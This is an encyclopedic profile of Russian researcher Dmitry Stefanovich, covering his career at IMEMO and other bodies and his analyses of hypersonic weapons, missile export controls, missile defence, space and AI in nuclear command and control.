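# Dmitry Stefanovich: Russian researcher on arms control and emerging military technology

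## Who is Dmitry Stefanovich, and where has he worked?

Dmitry Stefanovich (Дмитрий Стефанович) is a Russian researcher on nuclear weapons, missiles and arms control. He is a research fellow at the Center for International Security of IMEMO RAN, the Russian Academy of Sciences' Primakov Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow. He still held that post on 3 November 2026, when he discussed Israeli attacks on Iranian scientists on the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва, according to the station's guest page *Дмитрий Стефанович*. He studies strategic weapons (long-range nuclear weapons and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them), precision missiles, weapons in space, and how new technologies, including artificial intelligence, affect relations between nuclear powers.

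Foreign specialists have reason to read Stefanovich because Russia and the United States hold the two largest nuclear arsenals, the Russian government says little in public about how its own forces work, and he writes about them in English as well as Russian. He offers an informed reading of open material and claims no inside knowledge. In *Dmitry Stefanovich on Russia's Nuclear Forces and Doctrine*, an interview for the magazine The Diplomat, Gady (2019) asked him how Russia organises its nuclear forces. Stefanovich replied that no open information shows how the defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which looks after the warheads, shares that work with the armed services. His published profiles list no post in government, the armed forces or the arms industry.

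One term that recurs throughout his writing is *strategic stability*, which in the narrow sense means a situation in which no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Topychkanov (2020) adds that leaders on each side also do not expect the other side to strike first. Expectations matter because a government that does not want war may still strike first if it believes an attack is coming.

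Many people use the phrase "strategic stability" far more loosely. The leaders of Russia's defence ministry have at times counted international terrorism and the contest over information among the things that affect it. A 2023 American report on the country's strategic posture uses a different broad definition, which covers political relations as well as the military balance and requires that neither side see a pressing need or a real chance to gain by force at the other's expense. Stefanovich sets out these variants in *Стабильная стратегичность* (roughly, "Stable Strategicness"), a September 2026 article in the journal Russia in Global Affairs, and finds the narrow definitions the most elegant. They also have a practical advantage, because they let an analyst ask whether a particular missile or radar gives anybody a reason to fire first, whereas the ministry's version excludes almost nothing.

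*Early warning* means the satellites and ground radars that detect missile launches, so that a government learns of an attack in time to respond. It is part of *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), the people and systems that warn, direct and control nuclear forces. Early warning can strengthen or weaken stability. When Vladimir Putin announced in 2019 that Russia would help China build a warning system, Stefanovich told an interviewer that the effect would be good if the system did no more than inform Chinese leaders quickly and accurately. But he expected a further build-up of missiles if Beijing then reshaped its nuclear forces around preventive strikes.

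*Track 2 dialogue* is talk about security between unofficial experts from different countries; in *track 1.5*, officials join them informally. Such meetings between Russians and Westerners continued after the invasion of Ukraine. The European Leadership Network (2025), a group of more than 450 past, present and prospective European leaders, listed both kinds among its work between June 2024 and February 2025. Stefanovich has taken part in "numerous" dialogues according to the Institute for Security and Technology's profile *Dmitry Stefanovich*, and in "several" according to PIR Center's profile *Stefanovich, Dmitry V*. Neither profile names one, so it is hard to measure how much of this work he does.

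### Education

Stefanovich graduated with honours from the National Research Nuclear University MEPhI, formerly the Moscow Engineering Physics Institute, which remains a main training centre for Russia's nuclear industry. He studied international relations, focusing on international scientific and technological cooperation, according to IMEMO's staff page *Dmitry Stefanovich*. He earned a "specialist" degree, which Russian students complete in a single course, usually about five years long, instead of taking separate bachelor's and master's degrees.

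Stefanovich trained in policy at a school for nuclear engineers. Such a course prepares people to handle agreements and joint projects in technical fields, not to design warheads or model missile flight. That background suits writing about how weapons affect relations between states, but is less suited to judging whether a given weapon will perform as its makers promise. His profiles don't list a graduation year or a doctorate.

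### Posts and memberships

Most of the dates below come from the PIR Center profile and a second profile on the same site, *Dmitry Stefanovich*. His starting date at the Russian International Affairs Council comes from Topychkanov's volume.

| Dates | Body | What it is | His tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2016 | Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC) | Moscow think tank that the Russian state set up in 2010 | Listed expert; writes columns |
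| No date given | Valdai Discussion Club | Moscow forum and think tank; Putin speaks at its annual meeting | Listed expert |
| 2019 | Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) | Peace research institute at the University of Hamburg | Visiting fellowship |
| By April 2020 | IMEMO RAN | Research institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences | Job |
| Since 2022 | PIR Center | Moscow think tank on nuclear non-proliferation | Seat on the Advisory Board |
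| 2022–2023 | P5 Young Professionals Network | Pilot network of academics from the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises | Member of the first team |
| Since 2023 | N5 Expert Level Track | Expert group; the name points to the same five powers | Member |
| Since 2024 | Council for Foreign and Defense Policy (SVOP) | Russian association of foreign-policy scholars, officials and journalists | Member |

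Of Stefanovich's affiliations, only IMEMO is clearly a job. He works in the Sector of Military Economy and Innovations at its Center for International Security, which fits his interest in what states build and why. The center handles arms control in the strict sense in a separate Sector for Non-Proliferation and Arms Limitation. *How Cozy Is Russia and China's Military Relationship?* (Trenin, 2019) lists Dmitri Trenin, a well-known Russian foreign-policy analyst, as a lead researcher in that sector. Stefanovich is a research fellow, a lower rank in Russian academia.

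Stefanovich is listed in the *Experts* directory of the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a much looser tie than a job. The directory also includes professors from other institutes, a political scientist who works independently on Middle Eastern conflicts, and the vice-chairman of a foreign relations council in Karachi. Foreign editors often introduce Stefanovich as a "RIAC expert", which means the council publishes him but doesn't imply that he speaks for it.

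Governments were more closely involved in the P5 network. The five powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed to launch it at a meeting on 2–3 December 2021, under French leadership, according to CSIS's *P5 Young Professionals Network*. Russia invaded Ukraine less than three months later, but the network still began work, and Stefanovich served on its first team. PIR Center gives only the N5 track's name and starting year, so the track's organisers and results remain unclear.

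His 2019 fellowship in Hamburg is the only post at a Western institution listed in any of his profiles. Since 2022, he has joined only Russian organizations and forums that bring Russians together with experts from the other four powers.

### When he joined IMEMO

Stefanovich probably joined IMEMO between November 2019 and April 2020, though no profile gives the date. Before that, he joined a University of Hamburg project on arms control and emerging technologies. The university launched it in May 2019, as VCDNP's *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* (2019) reports, and a United Nations report from that October lists IFSH as his only affiliation. In November 2019, Gady called him an independent analyst and RIAC expert. An early, undated profile by the European Leadership Network mentions only RIAC and Hamburg. He is described as a research fellow at IMEMO in the April 2020 notes on contributors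 to Topychkanov's volume, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published and which covers AI in Russian strategic weapons among other subjects.

This evidence is inconclusive. Gady's short biography omits Stefanovich's fellowship in Hamburg that year, so it could have omitted IMEMO too. The SIPRI note also lists him at IMEMO and in Hamburg at the same time, while later profiles date the Hamburg fellowship only to 2019. Either the note was slightly out of date when SIPRI published it, or the two posts overlapped, in which case he was at IMEMO before the end of 2019.

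The autumn 2019 interview about China's warning system probably doesn't support an earlier date. The author's box beside it lists IMEMO, but the introduction calls Stefanovich only a RIAC expert. RIAC's website also uses the IMEMO title throughout his author page, so the box most likely shows his present job rather than the one he had when he gave the interview.

His work abroad had started before any of this. The essays in the SIPRI volume grew out of talks at a workshop in Colombo in February 2019, months before the Hamburg project began. At that point, his credentials were his connection to RIAC and his description of himself as an "independent military observer".

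### Vatfor and STRATDELA

He also co-founded Vatfor (Ватфор, sometimes Watfor), an information and analysis project on military affairs. *Sergey Poletaev*, an author biography that survives in a copy of a page from the Russian state broadcaster RT, says that Poletaev founded the project in 2017 with Oleg Makarov and Stefanovich. The Russian International Affairs Council's author page *Dmitry Stefanovich* independently calls him a co-founder, but the year and Makarov's role depend on the RT biography alone.

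Poletaev was born in Moscow in 1980 and has a background in journalism, which he studied at Moscow State University. He writes on Russian foreign policy and the war in Ukraine, and organises interviews, online political broadcasts and conferences. Most of Vatfor's visible output is on its channel on Telegram, a messaging service that carries much Russian military commentary. The channel's subtitle, "Автострадный think tank", is a pun on *avtostradny tank* ("motorway tank"), a Russian nickname for the fast Soviet tanks of the 1930s.

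According to PIR Center, Stefanovich and colleagues develop Vatfor and a second project on international security called STRATDELA, a name that suggests "strategic affairs". PIR Center does not say when STRATDELA was founded or how the two projects divide their work. An unsigned post on the Telegram channel is poor evidence of what Stefanovich thinks, because several people are behind the channel and the RT biography presents it as Poletaev's.

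### Consulting and speaking abroad

The best-documented work from Stefanovich's early career is an exercise on hypersonic weapons held in Geneva on 19 September 2019. These weapons manoeuvre towards their targets at more than five times the speed of sound. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran the exercise with the UN's disarmament office. Borrie and Porras (2019) report in *The Implications of Hypersonic Weapons for International Stability and Arms Control* that UNIDIR engaged Stefanovich to design the scenarios and act as lead facilitator. According to IFSH, he also gave the participants a primer on the technology. Sixteen governments sent representatives, and he was one of seven outside experts.

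His first scenario had two fictional nuclear powers backing rival armed groups in a distant conflict. Two other teams played countries in the region: one a power that needed the area's natural resources, the other its neighbour, which had strong conventional forces. One of the nuclear powers made a conventional strike that only partly succeeded, and the players had to deal with a second strike using hypersonic weapons. The second scenario was a dispute at sea among three nuclear-armed naval powers and two smaller states. It began when a submarine that had been spying on a rival's ships was sunk, and nobody could establish whether the sinking was deliberate. Partway through, the organisers added a cyber operation by an unknown party against one team's forces.

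In the game, teams that were the first to use hypersonic weapons liked the doubt over whether the warhead was nuclear or conventional, as long as they thought moving first gave them an advantage. The same doubt troubled them once others had used such weapons too. One team described its strike as conventional, while another told the imaginary Security Council that no hypersonic strike could count as conventional in those circumstances. Teams seriously considered proposals for a moratorium on use or testing only after they had had a chance to prove the technology for themselves.

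Borrie and Porras acknowledge that the results have limits. The participants knew that the exercise was about hypersonic weapons, which may have primed them to use the weapons or to hold back, and some complained that alliances and international institutions were hard to take into account. Afterwards, many thought the weapons had affected the course of the crises without deciding them, while one view was that they had made no difference. The exercise is clearer evidence about Stefanovich himself, because a UN body trusted a Russian researcher in his first year at a Western institute to design the crises that officials from sixteen governments would play through.

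Stefanovich was lead speaker for a session on hypersonic weapons at an event of the Missile Dialogue Initiative, run by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a defence think tank in London. IMEMO records the role but not the date. According to the European Leadership Network's current profile, *Dmitry Stefanovich*, he has also contributed to events at King's College London, the Royal United Services Institute, Pugwash (the scientists' movement against nuclear weapons) and the Federation Council, the upper house of Russia's parliament. The profile does not include his remarks.

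Stefanovich's invited talks have usually been about hypersonic weapons. On 27 October 2021 he was the speaker at a webinar of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), part of a series on deterrence and new technology. According to the event page, *Nuclear-Conventional Entanglement and Advent of Hypersonic Weapons* (2021), he discussed the spread of precision-guided long-range weapons. He took a related theme for a seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center. According to the announcement, *Hypersonic Weapons, Missile Defense and US-RUSSIA Strategic Stability*, the seminar would cover how misperception and a lack of dialogue destabilise relations between great powers. The announcement compares the mechanism to swords and shields, with each new missile defence prompting somebody to build a missile that can beat it, and each such missile prompting a search for a better defence.

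## What has he written about missiles, hypersonic weapons and space?

Stefanovich's main work on hypersonic weapons is a study of export controls that he wrote with Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI. The German and Swiss foreign ministries paid for it, and SIPRI published it in April 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Systems and Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (Brockmann and Stefanovich, 2022) examines whether the rules that limit trade in missiles already cover the new designs.

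The answer depends partly on what a hypersonic weapon is, and they find the name misleading. Ordinary long-range ballistic missiles also fly well above Mach 5, the hypersonic threshold, and an intercontinental missile's warhead can reach a distant target sooner than a glider can. The new weapons differ in that they manoeuvre at such speeds inside the atmosphere.

A *hypersonic glide vehicle* usually has no engine. A rocket carries it up and releases it, and it then flies on lift from its body, too low for distant ground radars to detect. A *hypersonic cruise missile* is powered for most of its flight, usually by a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air flowing through it at supersonic speed. Brockmann and Stefanovich distinguish both from the aeroballistic missile, a ballistic missile that stays mostly in the atmosphere and can steer there. They classify Russia's air-launched Kinzhal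 as aeroballistic, although the Russian government calls it hypersonic.

Some of these missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Russia says Kinzhal can carry either and that Avangard, its intercontinental glider, is nuclear only. The United States says it will put no nuclear warheads on its own hypersonic missiles, and China has left the role of its glider open. A government that sees a dual-capable missile coming cannot tell which warhead is on board. Because the missile can turn, the government may not know the target either, and it has little time to decide. In the worst case that Brockmann and Stefanovich describe, a government fears that it is about to lose its weapons and fires first, perhaps with nuclear weapons because it doubts its conventional ones. The players in the 2019 Geneva exercise were also unsure which warheads the missiles carried.

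### Counting the payload

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement among 35 states to restrict exports of missiles and related technology. Russia and the United States are members, but China is not. Category I of its control list covers complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with major parts such as rocket stages and re-entry vehicles. Members promise to refuse nearly all exports of these items, whatever warhead the buyer plans to use. Category II covers missiles with the same range but a smaller payload, and many components that also have civilian uses. Members decide on those sales case by case, unless the buyer wants the goods for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

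The members calculate payload weight differently for different types of missile. For a ballistic missile with a separating re-entry vehicle, they count the whole vehicle and everything in it. For a cruise missile, they count the munition, its release mechanism and a few extras such as countermeasures. The control list does not mention gliders, so officials have to choose which method to apply.

A hypothetical glider might weigh 700 kg, including a 300 kg warhead, and fly 2,000 km, but be unable to carry anything heavier. If officials treat it as a re-entry vehicle, its payload is 700 kg and it falls in category I. If they treat it as a cruise missile, they count only the 300 kg warhead and, say, 40 kg of release gear and countermeasures. The total of 340 kg is well below the threshold, so the glider falls in category II. A version that carried no explosive and destroyed its target by impact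 alone would have almost no payload to count.

There is a case for each reading. A glider flies on lift and steers throughout its flight, much as a cruise missile does, whereas a traditional re-entry vehicle has almost no lift. But the members have already agreed to treat manoeuvring warheads as re-entry vehicles, and the US government's unofficial handbook for the regime lists gliders as a possible example. Brockmann and Stefanovich lean towards that precedent. They add that the choice is also political, because it depends on how strictly the members want to control gliders.

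The gap is narrower than it appears from the arithmetic alone. Avangard, whose warhead they put at 2,000–4,000 kg, would pass the threshold under either method. The rocket that launches a glider is usually a category I item already, which keeps the complete weapon out of the looser rules. The ambiguity matters most when a seller offers a light glider by itself, or materials and know-how for one, since some controls on parts depend on the category of the finished weapon.

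Brockmann and Stefanovich make seven recommendations. To address the puzzle, they suggest a short amendment. The members could either list boost-glide systems among "complete rocket systems" or add a note that gliders count as re-entry vehicles. Either change would put most gliders in category I. They also recommend that the members keep reviewing heat-resistant materials and engines, publish more of their technical discussions and explain the rules to outsiders, above all China. Finally, the members should coordinate with the Wassenaar Arrangement, another export-control group, on reusable spacecraft; work with the Hague Code of Conduct, a set of openness measures for ballistic missiles; and enforce UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran.

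The category was still unclear four years later, according to Heller's *Hypersonic Weapons and International Law*, a February 2026 paper for the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies. Heller recommends much the same amendment but disagrees about cruise missiles. Brockmann and Stefanovich wrote in 2022 that most hypersonic cruise missiles would exceed the 500 kg threshold, while Heller thinks many would fall below it. Brockmann and Stefanovich's claim needs better evidence, because they cite only one interview with a government adviser and their own table of programmes gives no payload weight for any hypersonic cruise missile.

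Even a perfect amendment to the MTCR would not limit the leading programmes, because the regime restricts exports and leaves states free to build what they like for themselves. Any change to its control list also needs consensus, so Moscow and Washington each have a veto. Brockmann and Stefanovich claim only that export controls make the spread of missiles slower, costlier and easier to detect.

### Missile defence and the fear of a first strike

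In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Stefanovich explains why Russia built such weapons. In *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship* (Zhao and Stefanovich 2023), Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear-policy scholar, wrote the half on China and the United States, and Stefanovich wrote the half on Russia.

He starts from an old argument that defences can encourage attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 400 missiles and its rival can intercept 30. The interceptors hardly matter against all 400, but if the rival first destroys 360 missiles on the ground, it can then stop 30 of the remaining 40. He says this is why Russian planners worry about American defences that could never stop a full attack. They also worry about "left of launch", American officials' term for destroying missiles before they take off. The Russian general staff translates the phrase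 as "prelaunch intercept" and treats it as an essential part of US missile defence.

Stefanovich concludes that the US Navy's SM-3 interceptor is not yet a viable defence against newer Russian missiles. In 2020 an SM-3 hit a target that imitated an intercontinental missile, but the target lacked the decoys and other aids that those Russian missiles carry. In his view, Russia's deeper concern is that no treaty limits what the United States may build later. He also describes Russia's own growing defences at length, and suggests that Russian officials may understand American motives better as they build them.

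Stefanovich is less convincing on Russia's November 2021 test, in which it destroyed one of its own dead satellites with a missile fired from the ground. He suggests that this may have been a test of missile defence technology instead of an anti-satellite weapon, but the defence ministry announced a successful anti-satellite test in the title of the statement he cites. He is more convincing when he writes that the two kinds of weapon are almost impossible to tell apart.

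### Satellites as targets and as spotters

In 2020 Stefanovich published an article in the Nonproliferation Review on reconnaissance-strike systems, which link sensors, communications and precision weapons so that forces can hit a target soon after they find it. His Academy essay applies the idea to nuclear forces, where destroying missiles before launch requires finding them, including those that Russia moves around on trucks. He points to American budget diagrams from 2020 that show satellites over mobile launchers as part of "left of launch" (pre-launch) operations. Constant surveillance of all Russian territory still seems too ambitious to him, but he thinks round-the-clock watch over submarine bases and missile patrol areas may soon be possible. To counter such surveillance, Russia has prepared Peresvet, a ground-based laser that analysts believe can dazzle satellites.

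In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, Stefanovich (2025) examines attacks on satellites. An attacker can destroy a satellite, or temporarily blind or jam it. Hacking may be enough, and he warns that states could exploit how easily armed groups and criminals obtain malicious software. He considers strikes on nuclear command, control and communications, in space or on the ground, the greatest danger. Large numbers of small satellites, and rockets ready to replace them quickly, make such attacks less rewarding. In 2024, he and Yermakov wrote about the military uses of America's commercial space industry.

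Stefanovich thinks that because the great powers depend most on satellites, they might agree to leave certain ones alone, except perhaps in a direct war with each other. That is a large exception, because blinding a warning system would be most dangerous during such a war. His discussion of space is also selective, since he cites the US Space Force's wish for anti-satellite weapons but leaves out Russia's 2021 test of one.

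### Do Russia's hypersonic weapons make war less likely?

In a 2022 study, Brockmann and Stefanovich wrote that gliders and hypersonic cruise missiles "could undermine strategic stability", but allowed that they might also steady relations by ensuring that each side stays vulnerable. In 2025 Stefanovich wrote that Russia's hypersonic weapons had so far had "more of a stabilizing effect", but warned that larger American arsenals and better defences could upset relations later. The 2022 and 2025 assessments can both be true, because the earlier one is about what the weapons could do in anybody's hands.

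The 2025 article gives the stabilising claim only half a sentence, and most of the reasoning is in the Academy essay. If Russia can always get through American defences, the United States gains nothing by striking first and Russia has no need to fire early. The article adds that non-nuclear hypersonic weapons give a state at war another way to hit important targets, so it can put off using nuclear ones. It also suggests that states might need fewer nuclear warheads if each had a better chance of reaching its target.

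Independent technical work supports part of the argument about missile defence. David Wright of MIT and Cameron Tracy of Stanford model the flight of gliders using data from American tests. In *Hypersonic Weapons*, they explain that the interceptors the United States built to stop missiles in space cannot engage anything below about 100 km, because the air heats their infrared sensors. A glider can fly below that altitude, and they think this was probably why Russia developed Avangard.

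But they also note that decoys can defeat these interceptors, and Brockmann and Stefanovich wrote that ordinary intercontinental warheads may already be largely invulnerable to current defences. Russia could therefore retaliate before it had Avangard. The glider is insurance against future defences, and Stefanovich's essay gives a planned total of only twelve missiles.

Shorter-range gliders have a harder time against interceptors that work inside the atmosphere, such as the American Patriot. There, the contest depends on which object can turn more sharply. Wright and Tracy calculate sideways acceleration as

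*a* = *C*<sub>L</sub>*A*ρ*V*² / 2*m*

where *C*<sub>L</sub>*A* measures how much lift the body's shape and size produce, ρ is the density of the air, *V* is speed and *m* is mass. An interceptor needs two to three times the acceleration of its target. For a 160 kg interceptor and a 900 kg glider, they find that it must fly at roughly the glider's own speed. The newest Patriot interceptor reaches about Mach 6. To stay faster than that on the way down, a glider has to begin its final dive at about Mach 10, and to glide 1,000 km beforehand it has to start at about Mach 13.

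Turning also shortens a glider's range. In one of their examples, a glider at Mach 10 turns 30 degrees and then turns back, which shifts its path sideways by only about 100 km and cuts its total glide from 985 km to about 565 km. They conclude that manoeuvring warheads on ordinary ballistic missiles would do many of the same jobs as well or better. In *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, Wright and Tracy (2024) find that scramjet missiles burning hydrocarbon fuel are slower than gliders and vulnerable to the same interceptors. These results come from models of American vehicles, and the glider study concentrates on speeds up to Mach 12, so they do not establish how Avangard would perform at its reported Mach 20.

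In the Academy essay, Stefanovich wrote that at least one Kinzhal strike in Ukraine had shown the missile could penetrate defences, citing a Russian defence ministry briefing from March 2022. Ukraine has since shot down several Kinzhals, according to Heller. By February 2026 Russia had also deployed Avangard and the ship-launched Tsirkon, and China had fielded a glider. The United States had deployed no hypersonic weapon, though its army planned to field a first battery that year. Stefanovich's "so far" therefore refers to a period in which Russia did not face American hypersonic weapons.

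His point about delay is the hardest to test. Russia has fired Kinzhals at Ukraine with conventional warheads and has not used nuclear weapons, but it also had many slower conventional missiles to fire. Delay also requires the other side to believe that an approaching missile is not nuclear, and Kinzhal can carry either kind of warhead. Heller expects this doubt and the missiles' speed to push governments to attack launchers before they fire. Stefanovich sees that danger when the weapons are American. His 2025 article counts the Western lead in non-nuclear hypersonic weapons among the advantages that could make new technology "extremely destabilizing". He does not explain why NATO's planners should be less worried about Kinzhal.

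## What does he say about artificial intelligence in nuclear forces?

Most of what Stefanovich has written about artificial intelligence stems from a February 2019 workshop in Colombo, where SIPRI and the Pathfinder Foundation, a Sri Lankan think tank, gathered experts to discuss machine learning and nuclear weapons. Later that year he wrote an article on Russia's approach for RIAC, and a similar text became his chapter in Topychkanov's 2020 volume. Both are now outdated because the Russian research in them is from 2018 or earlier. He returned to the subject in about a page of his 2025 article on disruptive technologies.

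Stefanovich takes his definition of AI from the online encyclopaedia of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the country's land-based nuclear missiles. The entry, online by 2011, covers any model, system or device that imitates human perception and reasoning in war. That includes *expert systems*, programs that apply stored knowledge to a problem and can explain their answers. Saltini (2023) points out in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* that nuclear powers have used rule-based software since the Cold War. Such software differs greatly from today's large neural networks, which learn from data and whose reasoning is hard to trace. So when Stefanovich wrote in 2020 that the missile forces already used "AI elements" to support decisions, he may have meant fairly conventional software.

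### At headquarters and on board

Stefanovich separates software that helps commanders make and carry out decisions from software on board a weapon that controls it. He writes in the SIPRI chapter that the safeguards against error differ in kind and extent between the two, but he doesn't explain how. His examples suggest they differ because a commander can ask for a second sensor reading or reject the software's advice, but nobody can do that for a vehicle out of radio contact. Its designers therefore have to set the limits and test them before launch. By 2025 he had added that the categories can overlap, especially in drone swarms.

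He considers early warning the most important use of AI at headquarters. When sensors indicate a launch, software could estimate the attack's size, origin, likely damage and possible intent, then prepare a response. If leaders chose to retaliate, it could help move forces away from further strikes and revise the strike plan as new data came in. He presents these as suitable tasks for AI but offers little evidence that Russian software already does them.

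Estimating intentions is also different from counting missiles. A program would need past nuclear crises to learn from, and there have been few. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe this shortage of data as a common concern.

His firmest evidence comes from logistics. In 2015 a group of Russian researchers proposed a model of an automated system for supplying units that operate truck-mounted intercontinental missiles, including in wartime. They expected it to improve management, keep communications working under electronic attack and reduce the amount of information that units have to transmit. In 2018 another group tested a neural network that predicts how much working life a piece of equipment has left. The network determines which diagnostic signs matter and how much to weight each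 one. The full-scale experiment used civilian air conditioning, but Stefanovich thought the network could suit the missile forces, which keep extending the service life of old missiles.

The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) describes two groups of Russian authors, military writers and international-relations scholars, who only occasionally overlap. Stefanovich is one of the scholars, but the most useful part of his early work draws on obscure technical papers about subjects such as air conditioning and maintenance. These subjects have some strategic interest because, as the same survey recommends, governments should study how AI in auxiliary systems might affect the command of nuclear weapons.

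In 2019 Stefanovich considered targeting to be the most promising use of artificial intelligence in combat. Software that reads images can identify a target, locate it precisely and find its weak points, which helps planners decide how many warheads to assign and how powerful they should be.

His main example of on-board AI is Avangard, the intercontinental glider. Plasma builds up around it in the atmosphere and interferes with radio signals and its sensors, so it needs to steer with little outside help. He also suggests that AI could make a warhead change course at random, or make a decoy behave like a real warhead. Much of this is informed guesswork. As evidence of similar research on cruise missiles, he cites a 2017 newspaper article with a headline about self-learning missiles arriving in 2050.

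Poseidon, a large Russian underwater drone, needs autonomy for a different reason. A signal may not reach it, or an enemy may intercept the signal and locate the drone. Stefanovich wrote in 2019 that Poseidon could deliver a megaton-class nuclear warhead, gather information or lay mines precisely. In the 2020 chapter he called the nuclear role a "popular belief" and suggested that the drone might do the other jobs instead. His 2019 account agrees better with *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), which still describes Poseidon as nuclear-armed and reportedly autonomous once deployed.

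He also warned in 2019 that such drones would be very dangerous if they got out of control or clashed with an adversary's drones. He proposed preventing incidents through "good old international law", with additions to existing conventions and bilateral agreements. Su and colleagues later made a similar proposal, modelled on the 1972 and 1989 agreements between Moscow and Washington that were meant to prevent dangerous encounters between their forces.

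The two early texts differ in tone on whether these uses of AI make nuclear war more or less likely. In the RIAC article, Stefanovich suggests that better survival, accuracy and penetration of defences should strengthen strategic stability because they make retaliation more certain. That holds for survival, but accuracy and automated targeting also help a country destroy its rival's missiles first, which is the fear he attributes to Russian planners when the technology is American. He acknowledges in the same article that each side will see the other's progress as a threat. The SIPRI chapter leaves out this reassurance about stability and warns of an AI arms race, or even nuclear escalation by a state afraid of losing its deterrent.

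### Perimeter

Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, is a Soviet-built system for passing on launch orders after a nuclear attack has cut the normal links. Its signal rockets transmit the order to the forces during flight. Stefanovich prefers to call it another circuit of nuclear command and control. He says that humans always remain in the chain of decision, whereas Western writers often portray Perimeter as a doomsday machine that could fire on its own.

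But he also wrote in 2020 that a fully automated launch was technically feasible and that parts of it "may be in place already". In his account, people remain in the launch chain because Russia's leaders choose to keep them there, and those leaders could change their minds. If strategic stability deteriorated fast, for instance because the United States put intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles in Europe, he wrote that handing launch authority to Perimeter in advance "may once more be a possibility".

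He doesn't explain the reasoning, but it is easy to infer. Missiles based in Europe would reach Russian command posts sooner than missiles from America, and leaders who expect to die before they can order retaliation have a reason to authorize it in advance. The threat of automatic retaliation might also deter an attack. But a system with authority to launch could start a war because of a false alarm or a broken communications link. Stefanovich presents the scenario as a possibility and does not recommend it. His source is an interview with Colonel General Viktor Esin. The interview's headline is about a different response to American missiles in Europe, a doctrine of pre-emptive strike.

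More recent Russian statements fit his description of current practice. Su and colleagues quote Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". His wording leaves open a later change, as Stefanovich's did. Karakaev added that even the AI meant for routine tasks in his forces needed more study.

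### Officers who rely on the machine

In the RIAC article, Stefanovich worries most that officers could still formally assess the situation, make the decisions and use the weapons, but form their views solely from a machine's conclusions. He calls this "much more threatening", and raises it right after discussing an automated Perimeter. An enemy could also interfere with the data fed into the software, or with the software that prepares the decision.

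Suppose a warning program misclassifies a few satellite readings as missile launches. It then estimates the damage, infers an attempt to destroy the country's leadership and drafts a retaliatory strike. An officer confirms the assessment, a general endorses it and the president approves the plan, all without checking whether the readings were classified correctly.

Something close to the first step happened in 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because the system showed only a handful of missiles and he expected a real attack to be massive. He could compare the report with his own idea of what war would look like, and Stefanovich fears that officers will lose that independent standard.

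In the SIPRI chapter, Stefanovich objects that human actions will rest on "data provided exclusively by the machines", but he does not distinguish between relying on machines to collect data and relying on them to interpret it. Commanders have always needed machines to detect missiles on the other side of the world. The newer danger is that the machine also interprets the data. Separate sensors, and software that shows how it reached its conclusions, would help with that problem, though commanders would still rely on radar.

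Later research supports this worry. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically *automation bias*, and Su and colleagues warn that operators may come to mistake the software's suggestions for their own judgement. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that an opaque recommendation from conventional military software can also push a commander towards acting, and that the resulting strike may hit something the other side needs for its nuclear deterrent.

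### The dispute over human control

By 2025 Stefanovich was writing more about diplomacy than about hardware. He thinks abolishing all autonomy in weapons is unrealistic, but he recognizes that autonomy blurs human responsibility for killing. As a more modest step, he proposes some transparency about the chain of decisions between an operator and a weapon such as an anti-ship missile or an air-defence system, and about how staff use decision-support software in early warning.

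In the same passage, Stefanovich writes that American attempts to impose a view on "meaningful human control" of AI, mainly in nuclear command, ignore how sensitive the field is and look "rather cynical". He notes that the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, has said that AI will enhance nuclear command and control. He also cites a $99.7 million Space Force contract with Anduril, whose Lattice software is to exchange and process data from military satellites autonomously, including early-warning data. In a footnote he mentions Lavender, software that Israel used to designate targets in Gaza, as an example of people approving what a machine suggests.

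The phrase he puts in quotation marks does not fit American policy well. Su and colleagues report that the United States largely avoids the word "control" in talks on conventional autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The American commitment is stricter for nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them.

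It is also consistent to want AI in early warning and a person in charge of launching. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, reads this as agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. A president can keep that commitment and still buy faster software to sort satellite data.

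The American promise of 2022 is harder to judge because it also covers actions that *inform* the decision. If Lattice combined warning data and nobody checked the result, whether the United States had broken this promise would depend on which actions count as critical, and Su and colleagues find that governments have yet to define them fully. Stefanovich has therefore not shown hypocrisy, but the promise is too vague to rule it out.

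"Impose" is also too strong. France and Britain joined the United States in a 2022 paper on the principle, China affirmed it in Lima, and Pakistan endorsed an international text in 2024 that includes it. By Chernavskikh and Palayer's count, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have made such a commitment. Washington did push for wider support, but when it sought backing for its 2023 declaration on military AI, it left out the line on nuclear weapons because officials from non-nuclear states had questioned it. Some feared that a rule about human control would make human decisions to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

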